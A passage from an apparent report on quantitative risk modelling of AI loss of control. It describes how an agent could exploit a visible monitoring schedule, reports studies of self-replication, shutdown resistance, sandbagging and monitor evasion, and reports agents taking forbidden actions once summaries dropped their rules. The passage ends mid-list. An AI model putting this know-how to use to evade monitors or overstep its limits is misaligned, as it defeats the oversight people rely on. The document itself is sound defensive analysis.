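Suppose a reviewer can watch only one of two routes each day. The agent succeeds 60% of the time on route 1 if it is unwatched, 30% on route 2 if it is unwatched, and 10% on whichever route is watched. An analyst who assumes a fixed 90% chance that the agent takes route 1 would watch that route every day and expect the agent to succeed 12% of the time. An agent that responds to the monitoring would switch to route 2 and succeed 30% of the time.

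The reviewer can do better by watching route 1 on five randomly chosen days out of seven and route 2 on the others. The agent's chance is then about 24% on either route, so switching doesn't help it. This works only if the agent cannot see which route the reviewer is watching. If it can, its chance rises to 39%, and the reviewer would do better to watch route 1 every day.

### When the adversary's goal is unknown

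Both the terrorism example and the reviewer's schedule assume that the adversary wants to succeed. With an AI model, the analyst may not know whether it has a harmful goal, what that goal is, or whether it will respond to safeguards. A fixed probability may describe simple accidents well. But a model trying hard to finish a task might look for a way round a safeguard without aiming to escape control. The objection from the terrorism example still applies to such a model, because it responds to safeguards even though it has no hostile intent.

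*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the hardest case as an "agentic insider threat", an agent that acquired a wrong goal in training and behaves well whenever people test it. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This follows from the definition, but doesn't establish that real agents can always tell a test from ordinary use. Brown and Cox's argument supports a narrower worry. An agent's behaviour in a test depends on what it knows during the test, so if it can recognise tests, how often it misbehaves in them may be a poor guide to how often it misbehaves in use.

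A game model must specify what the agent prefers. The analyst can test safeguards against several possible goals, such as finishing the task whatever the consequences, avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, and choose the safeguards whose worst result is least bad. This adapts Brown and Cox's approach, which considers different possibilities for the attacker's information rather than its goals. The analyst does not have to give each goal a probability, but may still leave out the agent's actual goal, and including every imaginable goal could make all the safeguards look equally poor.

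Lippmann and colleagues' system assumes that any attacker, whatever its skill or aims, will exploit every vulnerability it can reach. For an AI agent, this means assuming that the agent has the harmful goal (M in the coding agent's tree) and will find every open route. That is a reasonable basis for deciding which permissions to remove, but not for estimating how often attacks will happen.

It is easier to control what an agent knows than what its goals are. Phillips and Swiler warned that their attack templates and configuration file would be very valuable to an attacker. Lippmann and colleagues gave a similar warning about attack graphs, and recommended producing them in a physically protected place, preferably on a computer with no network connection. A coding agent with access to its company's files might be able to read the graph, the review schedule and the list of known gaps. Denying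 it access to these makes it harder for the agent to respond to the defences, whatever its goals are.

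## Evidence for the estimates at the leaves

All the probabilities in the coding agent's tree so far are invented. To replace them, an analyst needs to know three things about each step: how often the agent has the opportunity, how often it then tries (its propensity), and how often it succeeds when it tries (its capability). The estimate for the leaf is the product of the three:

$$P(\text{step}) = P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

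Suppose the agent can reach a payment account in half of its runs, tries to misuse it in one in 1,000 of those, and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. The probability of successful misuse per run is then 0.0004. An analyst who used the 80% from a capability test as the estimate for the leaf would overstate this probability by a factor of 2,000.

The company can largely work out the first factor from its own permissions and budgets. The other two are harder to find.

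### What a test score leaves out

A benchmark score of 80% is the share of chosen tasks that a model solved, but the step in the attack tree may be harder or easier than all of those tasks, and a real monitor may be watching. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes capability as only the source of a risk. Analyses that consider only capability often miss who is acting, what the target is and how the harm comes about.

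Rates of misbehaviour are also hard to use because they depend on how long the test runs. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that a rate measured at one step limit is not a risk per attempt. A high rate could come from an agent that keeps trying, a boundary that lets too much through, or both.

For example, suppose two agents each break out in 40% of runs of 100 steps. The first tries once per run and succeeds 40% of the time. The second tries ten times per run, and each try has a 5% chance of success, which also gives $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. In runs of 500 steps, the first agent's rate stays at 40% if it still tries only once, but the second agent tries 50 times and its rate rises to $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$. A company that lets agents work for days therefore needs to know how the number of attempts grows with the length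 of the run.

### Grading the evidence

In their review of the evidence for loss of control, Uuk and colleagues had 25 pairs of study and property to rate, because some of the 19 studies cover several of the eight properties. Three of the researchers rated each pair on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote:

- Construct validity is whether the test measures the intended property, for example deception and not memorised text.
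- Content validity is whether it covers the whole property.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the test.

Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence speculative. If most of the ratings were "proceed with caution", the property was weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on what the study found. If most were "reasonable", it was highly plausible or highly implausible. The overall verdict for a property depended on its best evidence, but became "speculative" if roughly equal numbers of studies supported and contradicted it.

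The last column shows how far the verdicts move under stricter or more generous scoring:

| Property | Ratings for / against | Verdict | Strict to generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (a wrong goal that fitted the training) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
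| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

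No study received a "reasonable" grade for external validity. This may never change for the most dangerous properties, because nobody can responsibly let a model spread across real networks to see whether it can. Low grades therefore reflect the limits of the tests more than the properties of the models.

The rule also loses information. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that a study with an alarming result in an artificial setting can get the same "speculative" label as one that found nothing. The grades are weak even though they picked studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results.

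The review's conclusion about situational awareness is its most outdated. Huang and colleagues tested whether newer models could recognise their stage of development and spot monitoring software, and the average score was 0.71 out of 1. These tests differ from the ones in the review, but an analyst should no longer assume that an agent cannot tell when it is being monitored.

Uuk and colleagues decline to merge the eight verdicts into one estimate. The threat models they reviewed treat the properties as necessary for loss of control, but nobody has shown that having all of them is enough, and no validated model describes how they combine. An analyst can therefore use the review's verdicts for some of the leaves, but the review doesn't help with the gates that combine them.

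### Newer tests of replication

The two studies of replication in the review disagreed partly because they tested different things. One ran a few integrated scenarios and found that models could replicate. The other, RepliBench, tested models on 86 separate tasks in 20 families, and its results suggested that they could not yet do so. Neither study showed a model replicating and then sustaining itself without help against realistic obstacles.

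*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) closes part of that gap by reporting the first experiments in which a model both broke into a machine and installed a complete working copy of itself there. Earlier work had shown these stages separately. In a 2025 study, for instance, a model with openly available weights copied itself in 70% of trials when it had direct access to the target machine. Analysts can no longer set their estimate for this capability close to zero on the grounds that models manage the stages only separately.

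The result also shows that the coding agent's tree is missing a source of compute, since none of its three sources covers compute taken from somebody else's machine. Adding this as a fourth source, with an invented probability of 0.1, raises the compute branch from 0.316 to 0.384 and $P(G)$ from 0.0019 to 0.0023. The increase is small because the agent already had other sources. If a company had closed off those three, the compute branch's probability would come entirely from the new leaf.

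When researchers instruct a model to copy itself, the result doesn't show its propensity to do so without being told. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several newer tests that try to measure propensity. PropensityBench has 5,874 scenarios, some about models spreading themselves. Another test covers resource acquisition and self-preservation in realistic settings, and a third measured resistance to shutdown in more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Running that many trials can give a very precise rate for the test, but it doesn't make the test more like a company's own deployment.

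*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a less direct test. The agent's job is to balance the load on a service while an automated process regularly shuts down parts of the service to reclaim resources, and the test checks whether the agent replicates itself in response. This is closer to ordinary work, but it mixes two of the factors, since an agent that never replicates may be unable to or may not try. To separate them, the analyst needs a second test in which the agent is told to replicate.

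### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI's method uses expert judgement to get from test scores to probabilities. Murray and colleagues developed it on cyberattacks by people who use AI:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories they considered allow 560 combinations, which they reduce using historical data and plausibility.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
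3. **Estimate the baseline.** Incident records, case studies and expert reviewers supply values for attacks without AI.
4. **Choose indicators.** Each factor that AI might change gets a relevant benchmark, with its tasks ranked by difficulty.
5. **Ask experts.** For about five tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimate what the factor would be if that task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve.
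6. **Simulate.** A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of yearly damage.

With $N$ attackers, $A$ attempts each, step probabilities $p_i$ and damage $D$, each draw gives:

$$\text{yearly damage} = N \times A \times \prod_i p_i \times D$$

Each $p_i$ is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded.

The experts follow a protocol called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then revise them alone. For each value, they give the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The protocol uses this format to reduce overconfidence.

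In the simulation, each draw takes all its values from one expert. Suppose one expert gives two steps a probability of 0.9 each and another gives them 0.1 each. Averaging the experts first gives 0.5 for each step and 0.25 for both steps succeeding. Keeping each expert's answers together gives 0.81 and 0.01 for both succeeding, which average 0.41. The second method is better here because an expert who thinks attackers are skilled tends to give high figures for every step.

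Murray and colleagues also discuss how finely to split a scenario. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark. But every split requires the analyst to name particular routes, and if experts picture different routes, their estimates may not describe any single coherent attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting where there is good data on the outcome but not on how attackers achieve it.

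To test the review of the baseline, the researchers altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert and wrote false justifications for them. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about that reviewer, but the test covered only one person, in a field with many past attacks to compare estimates against.

### What the cyber models produced

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven, the AI of October 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline. No single factor explained the rise across the scenarios, as AI sometimes increased the number of attacks and sometimes their success or the damage.

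The estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of the fall seems to be an artefact, because the language models playing the part of experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. When a baseline includes a small chance of enormous damage, cutting off that tail lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

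The team used simulated experts because human experts were so hard to recruit. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, and each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds.

On that scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Such a large difference can arise because the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage are each 70% lower, the total is $0.3^3 = 0.027$ of the human experts' figure, or about 37 times lower.

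The human experts' estimates varied too. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. The team also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were far from their colleagues but no less certain. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

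### What is missing for loss of control

SaferAI intends the method to cover loss of control as well, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The biggest obstacle is the lack of a baseline. A cybersecurity expert can start from the rate of ransomware attacks without AI and estimate how much AI changes it. Loss of control can't happen without AI, so the expert has to estimate the whole probability without a comparable rate to start from. Carlucci and colleagues raise a similar objection to quantifying the risk at all.

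The factors also change meaning when the attackers are AI agents. The number of attackers becomes the number of agents, and the attempts per attacker become the agents' propensity to attempt an attack. Unlike criminal groups, copies of one model may not make separate decisions.

The tests themselves can also be a shared cause. The calculation assumes that they show what a model can do. If the testers did not try hard enough, or the model deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on those tests is too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure, once included in the calculation, would outweigh every other parameter.

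The coding agent's tree shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every leaf is really twice as likely as the analyst estimated, which would make $P(G)$ 0.027. The average is then:

$$0.9 \times 0.0019 + 0.1 \times 0.027 \approx 0.0044$$

A one-in-ten doubt about the tests more than doubles the result, even though no individual estimate has changed.

### An AND gate tested by experiment

Some researchers have tested how conditions combine, which is evidence about the gates. *The Missing Boundary*, from a team at Tencent, reports experiments based on a common feature of long tasks. When an agent's history becomes too long for the model to read at once, software replaces it with a summary, which may keep the goal and the progress but drop a rule such as "wait for approval".

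The researchers varied three conditions separately: whether the task was urgent, whether the summary left out the rules, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. Five models worked on six kinds of simulated office and computing jobs, with 1,200 runs in total. The task was always legitimate and the agent could always finish it within the rules. The share of runs in which an agent took a forbidden action with a real effect in the simulation was:

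| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9% |
| Rules left out | 0% | 55% |

Two of the four results follow from the definition, because an agent cannot carry out a forbidden action that is impossible. The finding is therefore the difference between the other two, 9% and 55%. A strict AND gate would give zero instead of 9%, so the results only approximate one.

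In ten new kinds of job, all urgent and with a forbidden action available, agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs when the summary omitted the rules and in none of 250 runs when they had the full rules. On four of those jobs, agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in 0% when it kept them, which shows that the missing rules caused the violations, not the shortening. Urgency had a much smaller effect, raising the violation rate in the first six jobs from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available.

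An analyst can use these rates only with a figure for how often real summaries lose a rule, which the experiment does not supply because the researchers removed the rules on purpose. Suppose it happens in 2% of runs, and a forbidden action is possible in half of them. With the first set of jobs, the chance of a violation per run is:

$$0.5 \times (0.02 \times 0.55 + 0.98 \times 0.093) \approx 0.051$$

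If agents with intact rules never broke them, the risk would be 0.0055. Nearly all of the risk in the first calculation comes from the leak, so the 9% deserves more attention than the 55%. The risk changes ninefold depending on whether the leak is 9% or close to the zero found in the other ten jobs.

Rates measured in one setting are also a poor guide to rates in another. In the ten new jobs, rates ranged from 30% to 92% across models and from 20% to 100% across jobs.

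None of these violations required a hostile goal. In the coding agent's tree, M therefore has to cover cases where the agent is only trying to finish a job and the instruction to stop has been lost. A company that estimated M only from tests for hidden goals would underestimate it.

### Scoring motive, capability and evasion

Huang and colleagues' behavioural framework also treats risk as a combination of conditions, but it compares models as they are instead of changing one condition at a time. Besides the five tendencies in the motive score, it covers three kinds of capability (autonomous action, cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons) and five ways monitoring could fail. The researchers measured these 13 aspects with 29 tasks, averaged the aspect scores within each factor, and then multiplied the three averages.

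The averaging is harder to defend than the multiplication, because an agent needs only one way past a monitor, which suggests an OR gate. A model that scores 0.9 on one form of evasion and 0.1 on the other four averages 0.26, so it looks safer than a model that scores 0.4 on all five, even though the first model has one method that nearly always works.

The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, but they are not probabilities. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, failed in 32% of the simulated cases. The scores are more useful for ranking. Averaged over all the cases, a model's score has a correlation of 0.84 with its failure rate. For individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation drops to 0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation. The score is therefore a better guide to which model is riskier than to where a particular model will fail.

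The test also favours the formula somewhat. A case counted as a failure only if the model both completed the harmful task and got past the monitor, so capability and evasion were both necessary by definition. In the published examples, the instructions also give the model much of its motive. A high correlation doesn't show that the three scores should be multiplied, since their sum might also correlate well.

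The separate factors are more informative than the total. Models were good at noticing monitoring but much less inclined to act against it, averaging 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for hiding their abilities. Turning on extended reasoning raised the motive score by 18% to 33% in the Qwen models that can run with or without it. An estimate made at one setting may therefore be wrong for the same model at another.

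Huang and colleagues also tried two safeguards on Qwen3.5-27B. Extra training against its three worst tendencies cut failures from 32% to 25%, as much as training against all five, and cost less general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect cut them from 32% to 30%. If the two safeguards worked independently, using both would give:

$$0.32 \times \frac{0.25}{0.32} \times \frac{0.30}{0.32} \approx 0.23$$

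The measured rate with both safeguards was 22%, close to the estimate from multiplying their separate effects. Few studies have measured two safeguards for an AI agent both separately and together. But this test covered only one model and 400 cases, and the monitor's effect on its own is small enough that it could be due to chance.

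## Missing branches and long chains of steps

Two analysts with the same evidence can reach different probabilities for the root because they lay out their trees differently. Leaving out routes under an OR gate tends to lower the root's probability, as does listing more steps under an AND gate.

### A car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 on what happens when a fault tree lacks some of its branches. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 such failures each branch caused. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

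People who saw a shortened tree should have moved the share of the missing branches to "all other problems". The last column shows how large that branch should have been, judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree:

| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
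| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students with a shortened tree moved only 16% of the missing share to "all other problems". They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

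The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students to the missing branches. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, but the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

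The experiment had no data on why cars actually fail to start, so it shows only that the groups' answers were inconsistent. The shares also had to add up to 100, whereas the probabilities of an attack tree's branches don't have to add up to 100%. But in a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree judged the car less likely to fail to start. An analyst who forgets a route in an attack tree will probably make the same mistake and underestimate the probability of the root.

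Forgetting an item under an AND gate instead makes the tree overstate the risk. This would happen if the coding agent's tree left out a cloud company's checks on new customers.

Some kinds of omission are common enough to put on a checklist. Slovic and colleagues include among them the failure to foresee how people respond to safety measures. For example, dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged building on flood plains, and average yearly losses went up. Human reviewers could likewise read an agent's work less carefully once they know a monitor is also checking it.

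### Why splitting a branch makes it look likelier

Tversky and Koehler explain this kind of result in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For instance, "death by accident" covers the same cases as "death by road accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people generally give the longer description a higher probability.

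In the theory, each description has a level of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. With $s(H)$ for the support for a hypothesis and $s(A)$ for the support for its alternative, the judged probability is:

$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

Suppose an analyst considers whether an agent could obtain compute, and the support is 1 for "it could" and 4 for "it could not". The judged probability that it could is $1/5 = 0.20$. This probability can change without the analyst learning anything new about the agent. If listing particular sources of compute raises the support for "it could" to 1.5, the probability rises to $1.5/5.5 \approx 0.27$. If the analyst instead lists everything that could stop the agent, and this raises the support for "it could not" to 6, the probability falls to $1/7 \approx 0.14$.

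Tversky and Koehler found that when a hypothesis is split into parts, people's estimates for the parts add up to more than their estimate for the whole. They found the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking experts how many runs in 1,000 would go wrong may therefore help, but it is unlikely to be enough, because the car experiment asked for frequencies and the missing branches still had a large effect.

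The higher estimate can be the right one, because a detailed list may remind an analyst of a real route. It may also make an unlikely route seem more likely than it is. Analysts can check an estimate against past cases where these exist, but there are very few for loss of control.

### Ten steps at 0.8

A long chain of steps pushes the estimate down. If an attack needs ten steps and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability of all ten is:

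$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

The result would be 0.35 at 0.9 per step and 0.60 at 0.95. Few people can reliably tell these three per-step probabilities apart, but the choice between them changes the result more than fivefold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI threatens humanity, calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his main example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% for all six. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. By Silver's figures, the chance of passing the last two was 25%, but prediction market prices implied 74%.

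Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such estimates:

- **Forgetting to condition.** The probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier ones have happened. Even people who know this find it hard to imagine how much those earlier successes would change their minds.
- **Ignoring other routes.** The outcome may not need every stage on the list.
- **Preferring moderate figures.** People are reluctant to say 95%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

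A single election that Yudkowsky chose after the surprise is weak evidence that the method usually fails. The mathematics of the method is also sound. For any steps $A_1$ to $A_n$, it is always true that:

$$P(A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i \mid A_1 \land \dots \land A_{i-1})$$

Jeff Kaufman makes this defence in a reply attached to Yudkowsky's post, which criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman says his probabilities were already conditional, and that he left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on the post quotes a participant in a forecasting project who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

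The real difficulty is supplying the right conditional probabilities. Suppose half of the agents a company might deploy are strong and complete each step 95% of the time, while the other half are weak and complete it 65% of the time. The average for each step is 80%, but the chance that an agent completes all ten is:

$$0.5 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.65^{10} \approx 0.31$$

This is nearly three times the 0.11 from multiplying the averages. An agent that has completed nine steps is almost certainly strong, so its chance of completing the tenth is 94%. An analyst who assigns 80% to every step ignores this evidence from the earlier successes.

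### One safeguard, three answers

Both effects can appear in a single leaf. In the coding agent's tree, monitoring fails (S1) with a probability of 0.3. Instead of estimating this directly, an analyst could list four ways in which the monitor might break down, any of which would be enough. Another could list four checks, all of which would have to miss the agent. These are both reasonable descriptions of the same event. With invented but moderate estimates for each item, and treating the items as independent, the results are:

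| How the analyst describes S1 | Estimate per item | S1 | $P(G)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0019 |
| Four ways to break down (OR) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.0030 |
| Four checks that all miss the agent (AND) | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.0008 |

The highest value of $P(G)$ is almost four times the lowest. To match the direct estimate of 0.3, each item would need a probability of about 0.09 under the OR gate and 0.74 under the AND gate. Most readers would have found the estimates of 0.15 and 0.60 just as sensible.

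### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Models of AI catastrophe use both kinds of layout. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions to all hold. Three make up the branch for unsafe goals. The other three are that superintelligence through repeated self-improvement is possible, that people build an AI system that can start this process, and that containment fails.

The tree has many OR gates lower down. Each approach to making the goals safe can fail in ten ways, because there are five kinds of failure, such as a flawed theory or a coding error, and each can happen before or during the self-improvement.

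Barrett and Baum gave none of these items a probability because they considered the values too uncertain. Even modest guesses would combine into very different results in different parts of the tree. If each of the six conditions at the top had a 50% probability, the catastrophe would have a probability of 1.6%, because all six must hold. If each of the ten failures further down had a 5% probability and they were independent, the approach would have a 40% chance of failing, because any one failure is enough.

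Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk" emphasises the OR gates. It describes several routes by which AI could become dangerously powerful or gain autonomy, and argues that any one of a number of them could lead to disaster.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a chain and did give probabilities. An existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each premise concerns the period up to 2070 and assumes the ones above it:

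| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over \$1 trillion of damage | 65% |
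| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Seemingly modest changes to the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to produce that increase. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

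Carlsmith recognised the danger of a long chain and discussed the multiple-stage objection. The 5% is a lower bound even on Carlsmith's own figures, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Carlsmith had deliberately made the versions consistent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the layout made no difference. A better test would be to give each version to a different group of people, as in the car experiment.

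Nate Soares, another researcher who expects AI to be catastrophic by default, used the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed systems disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
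| All three | 5% | 77% |

Soares considers even 77% too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen in ways the premises don't cover. But the layout can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%, because both estimates use the same three premises. They differ by a factor of almost five on the last premise, compared with 2.7 on the second and 1.3 on the first. The shared layout is useful because it shows which premise is most worth debating.

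In a later post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) applied the chain to survival instead of disaster. Soares put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence within our lifetimes at over 90%, arguing that survival requires technical, organisational and global conditions all to turn out well. Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions is correct if survival needs all of them, but the objection to long chains applies equally here. Someone who is unsure about everything and gives 50% to each item on a list would put the chance of disaster at 1.6% if the list had six steps towards disaster, but at 98.4% if it had six conditions for survival.

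Jackson and colleagues find that analyses in this tradition are difficult to use directly for setting risk thresholds or prioritising safeguards. The spread of these estimates is one reason to agree. A company can still learn from seeing which premises matter most, as comparing Carlsmith with Soares shows.

### Making room for what the tree leaves out

The simplest remedy for missing branches is to add one for "any other route". The car experiment suggests that this is not enough, since every group had such a branch and still gave it too small a share. With three branches missing, the students gave it about a third of the share it should have had, and the mechanics about half. An analyst's first estimate for this branch is therefore likely to be too low, perhaps by a factor of two or three if the tree omits a lot. It would be safer to base the estimate on how often past incidents followed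 routes that earlier trees had missed.

A company could also ask two teams to build trees separately and compare them. Suppose one team finds 20 routes, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. Together they have found 23. If the teams worked independently and every route was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be:

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25$$

That suggests about two routes remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching two samples of animals and counting how many appear in both. But two security teams that learned from the same catalogue of attacks would find more of the same routes than independent teams would, and would probably miss the same unusual ones, so the estimate of two would be too low.

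For long chains, the analyst can estimate the same event in several ways, as in the S1 example, and investigate any disagreement. Carlsmith found this kind of cross-check "at least somewhat helpful". That is modest support, but the check takes little effort.

A further remedy allows for the whole model being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes the argument behind it is sound. Let $p$ be the calculated probability, $a$ the chance that the argument is sound, and $r$ the chance of catastrophe if it is not. The full probability is then:

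$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = a\,p + (1 - a)\,r$$

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Many of these errors would not change a paper's conclusion, but papers can also have serious flaws that nobody notices.

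Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an attack tree, the theory includes the assumption that the agent behaves like an adversary, the model is the choice of branches and gates, and the calculation is the arithmetic. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model 80% and the calculation 99%, the chance that all three are adequate is about 75%. The chance of harm if the argument fails is harder to estimate, and the figure used is usually little more than a guess.

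The allowance matters most for extreme results. If there is a 25% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe in that case, Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% rises only to about 6%, while Soares's 77% falls to 60%.

When the calculated chance of escape is very low, the possibility of a flaw in the tree can account for most of the overall risk. Suppose the company adds safeguards until the calculated chance that the coding agent escapes is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the tree has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of escape if it does, the overall chance of escape is about one in 10,000. Another safeguard that cut the calculated chance tenfold would lower the overall chance by less than 1%. Halving the chance of a serious flaw would nearly halve it. The company's money would then be better spent on a second tree from an independent team than on another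 safeguard.

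## Threat models that AI developers and evaluators use

Anthropic analyses the risk of losing control of its models in a safety case, which is a written argument, rather than in an attack tree. The company makes numbered claims about the models, gives evidence for each, and ends with a rating for the overall risk. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes the company's 2025 pilot as the first safety case from a leading developer to cover the kind of misalignment that involves loss of control. Anthropic showed the full text to an internal review team and to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and published a redacted version (Anthropic, 2025).

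The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall. The report also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons, but the part on misalignment is the most relevant to loss of control.

### Eight pathways

The top-level threat in Anthropic's analysis is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that raises the risk of serious harm later. Loss of control is not itself the top-level outcome. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) prioritised versions of this threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half.

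That is awkward to use as the root of an attack tree. If a model's tampering raised the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 3%, a 50% increase, nobody could confirm afterwards that the risk had risen. For the coding agent's root, $G$, an investigator can check the end state from logs and bills. However, Anthropic's broader threat includes damage that a model does long before anyone loses control of it.

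Both editions list the same eight pathways, which are described routes from a model's behaviour to serious harm. In general terms, the model:

1. holds back effort across safety research
2. undermines particular pieces of safety research
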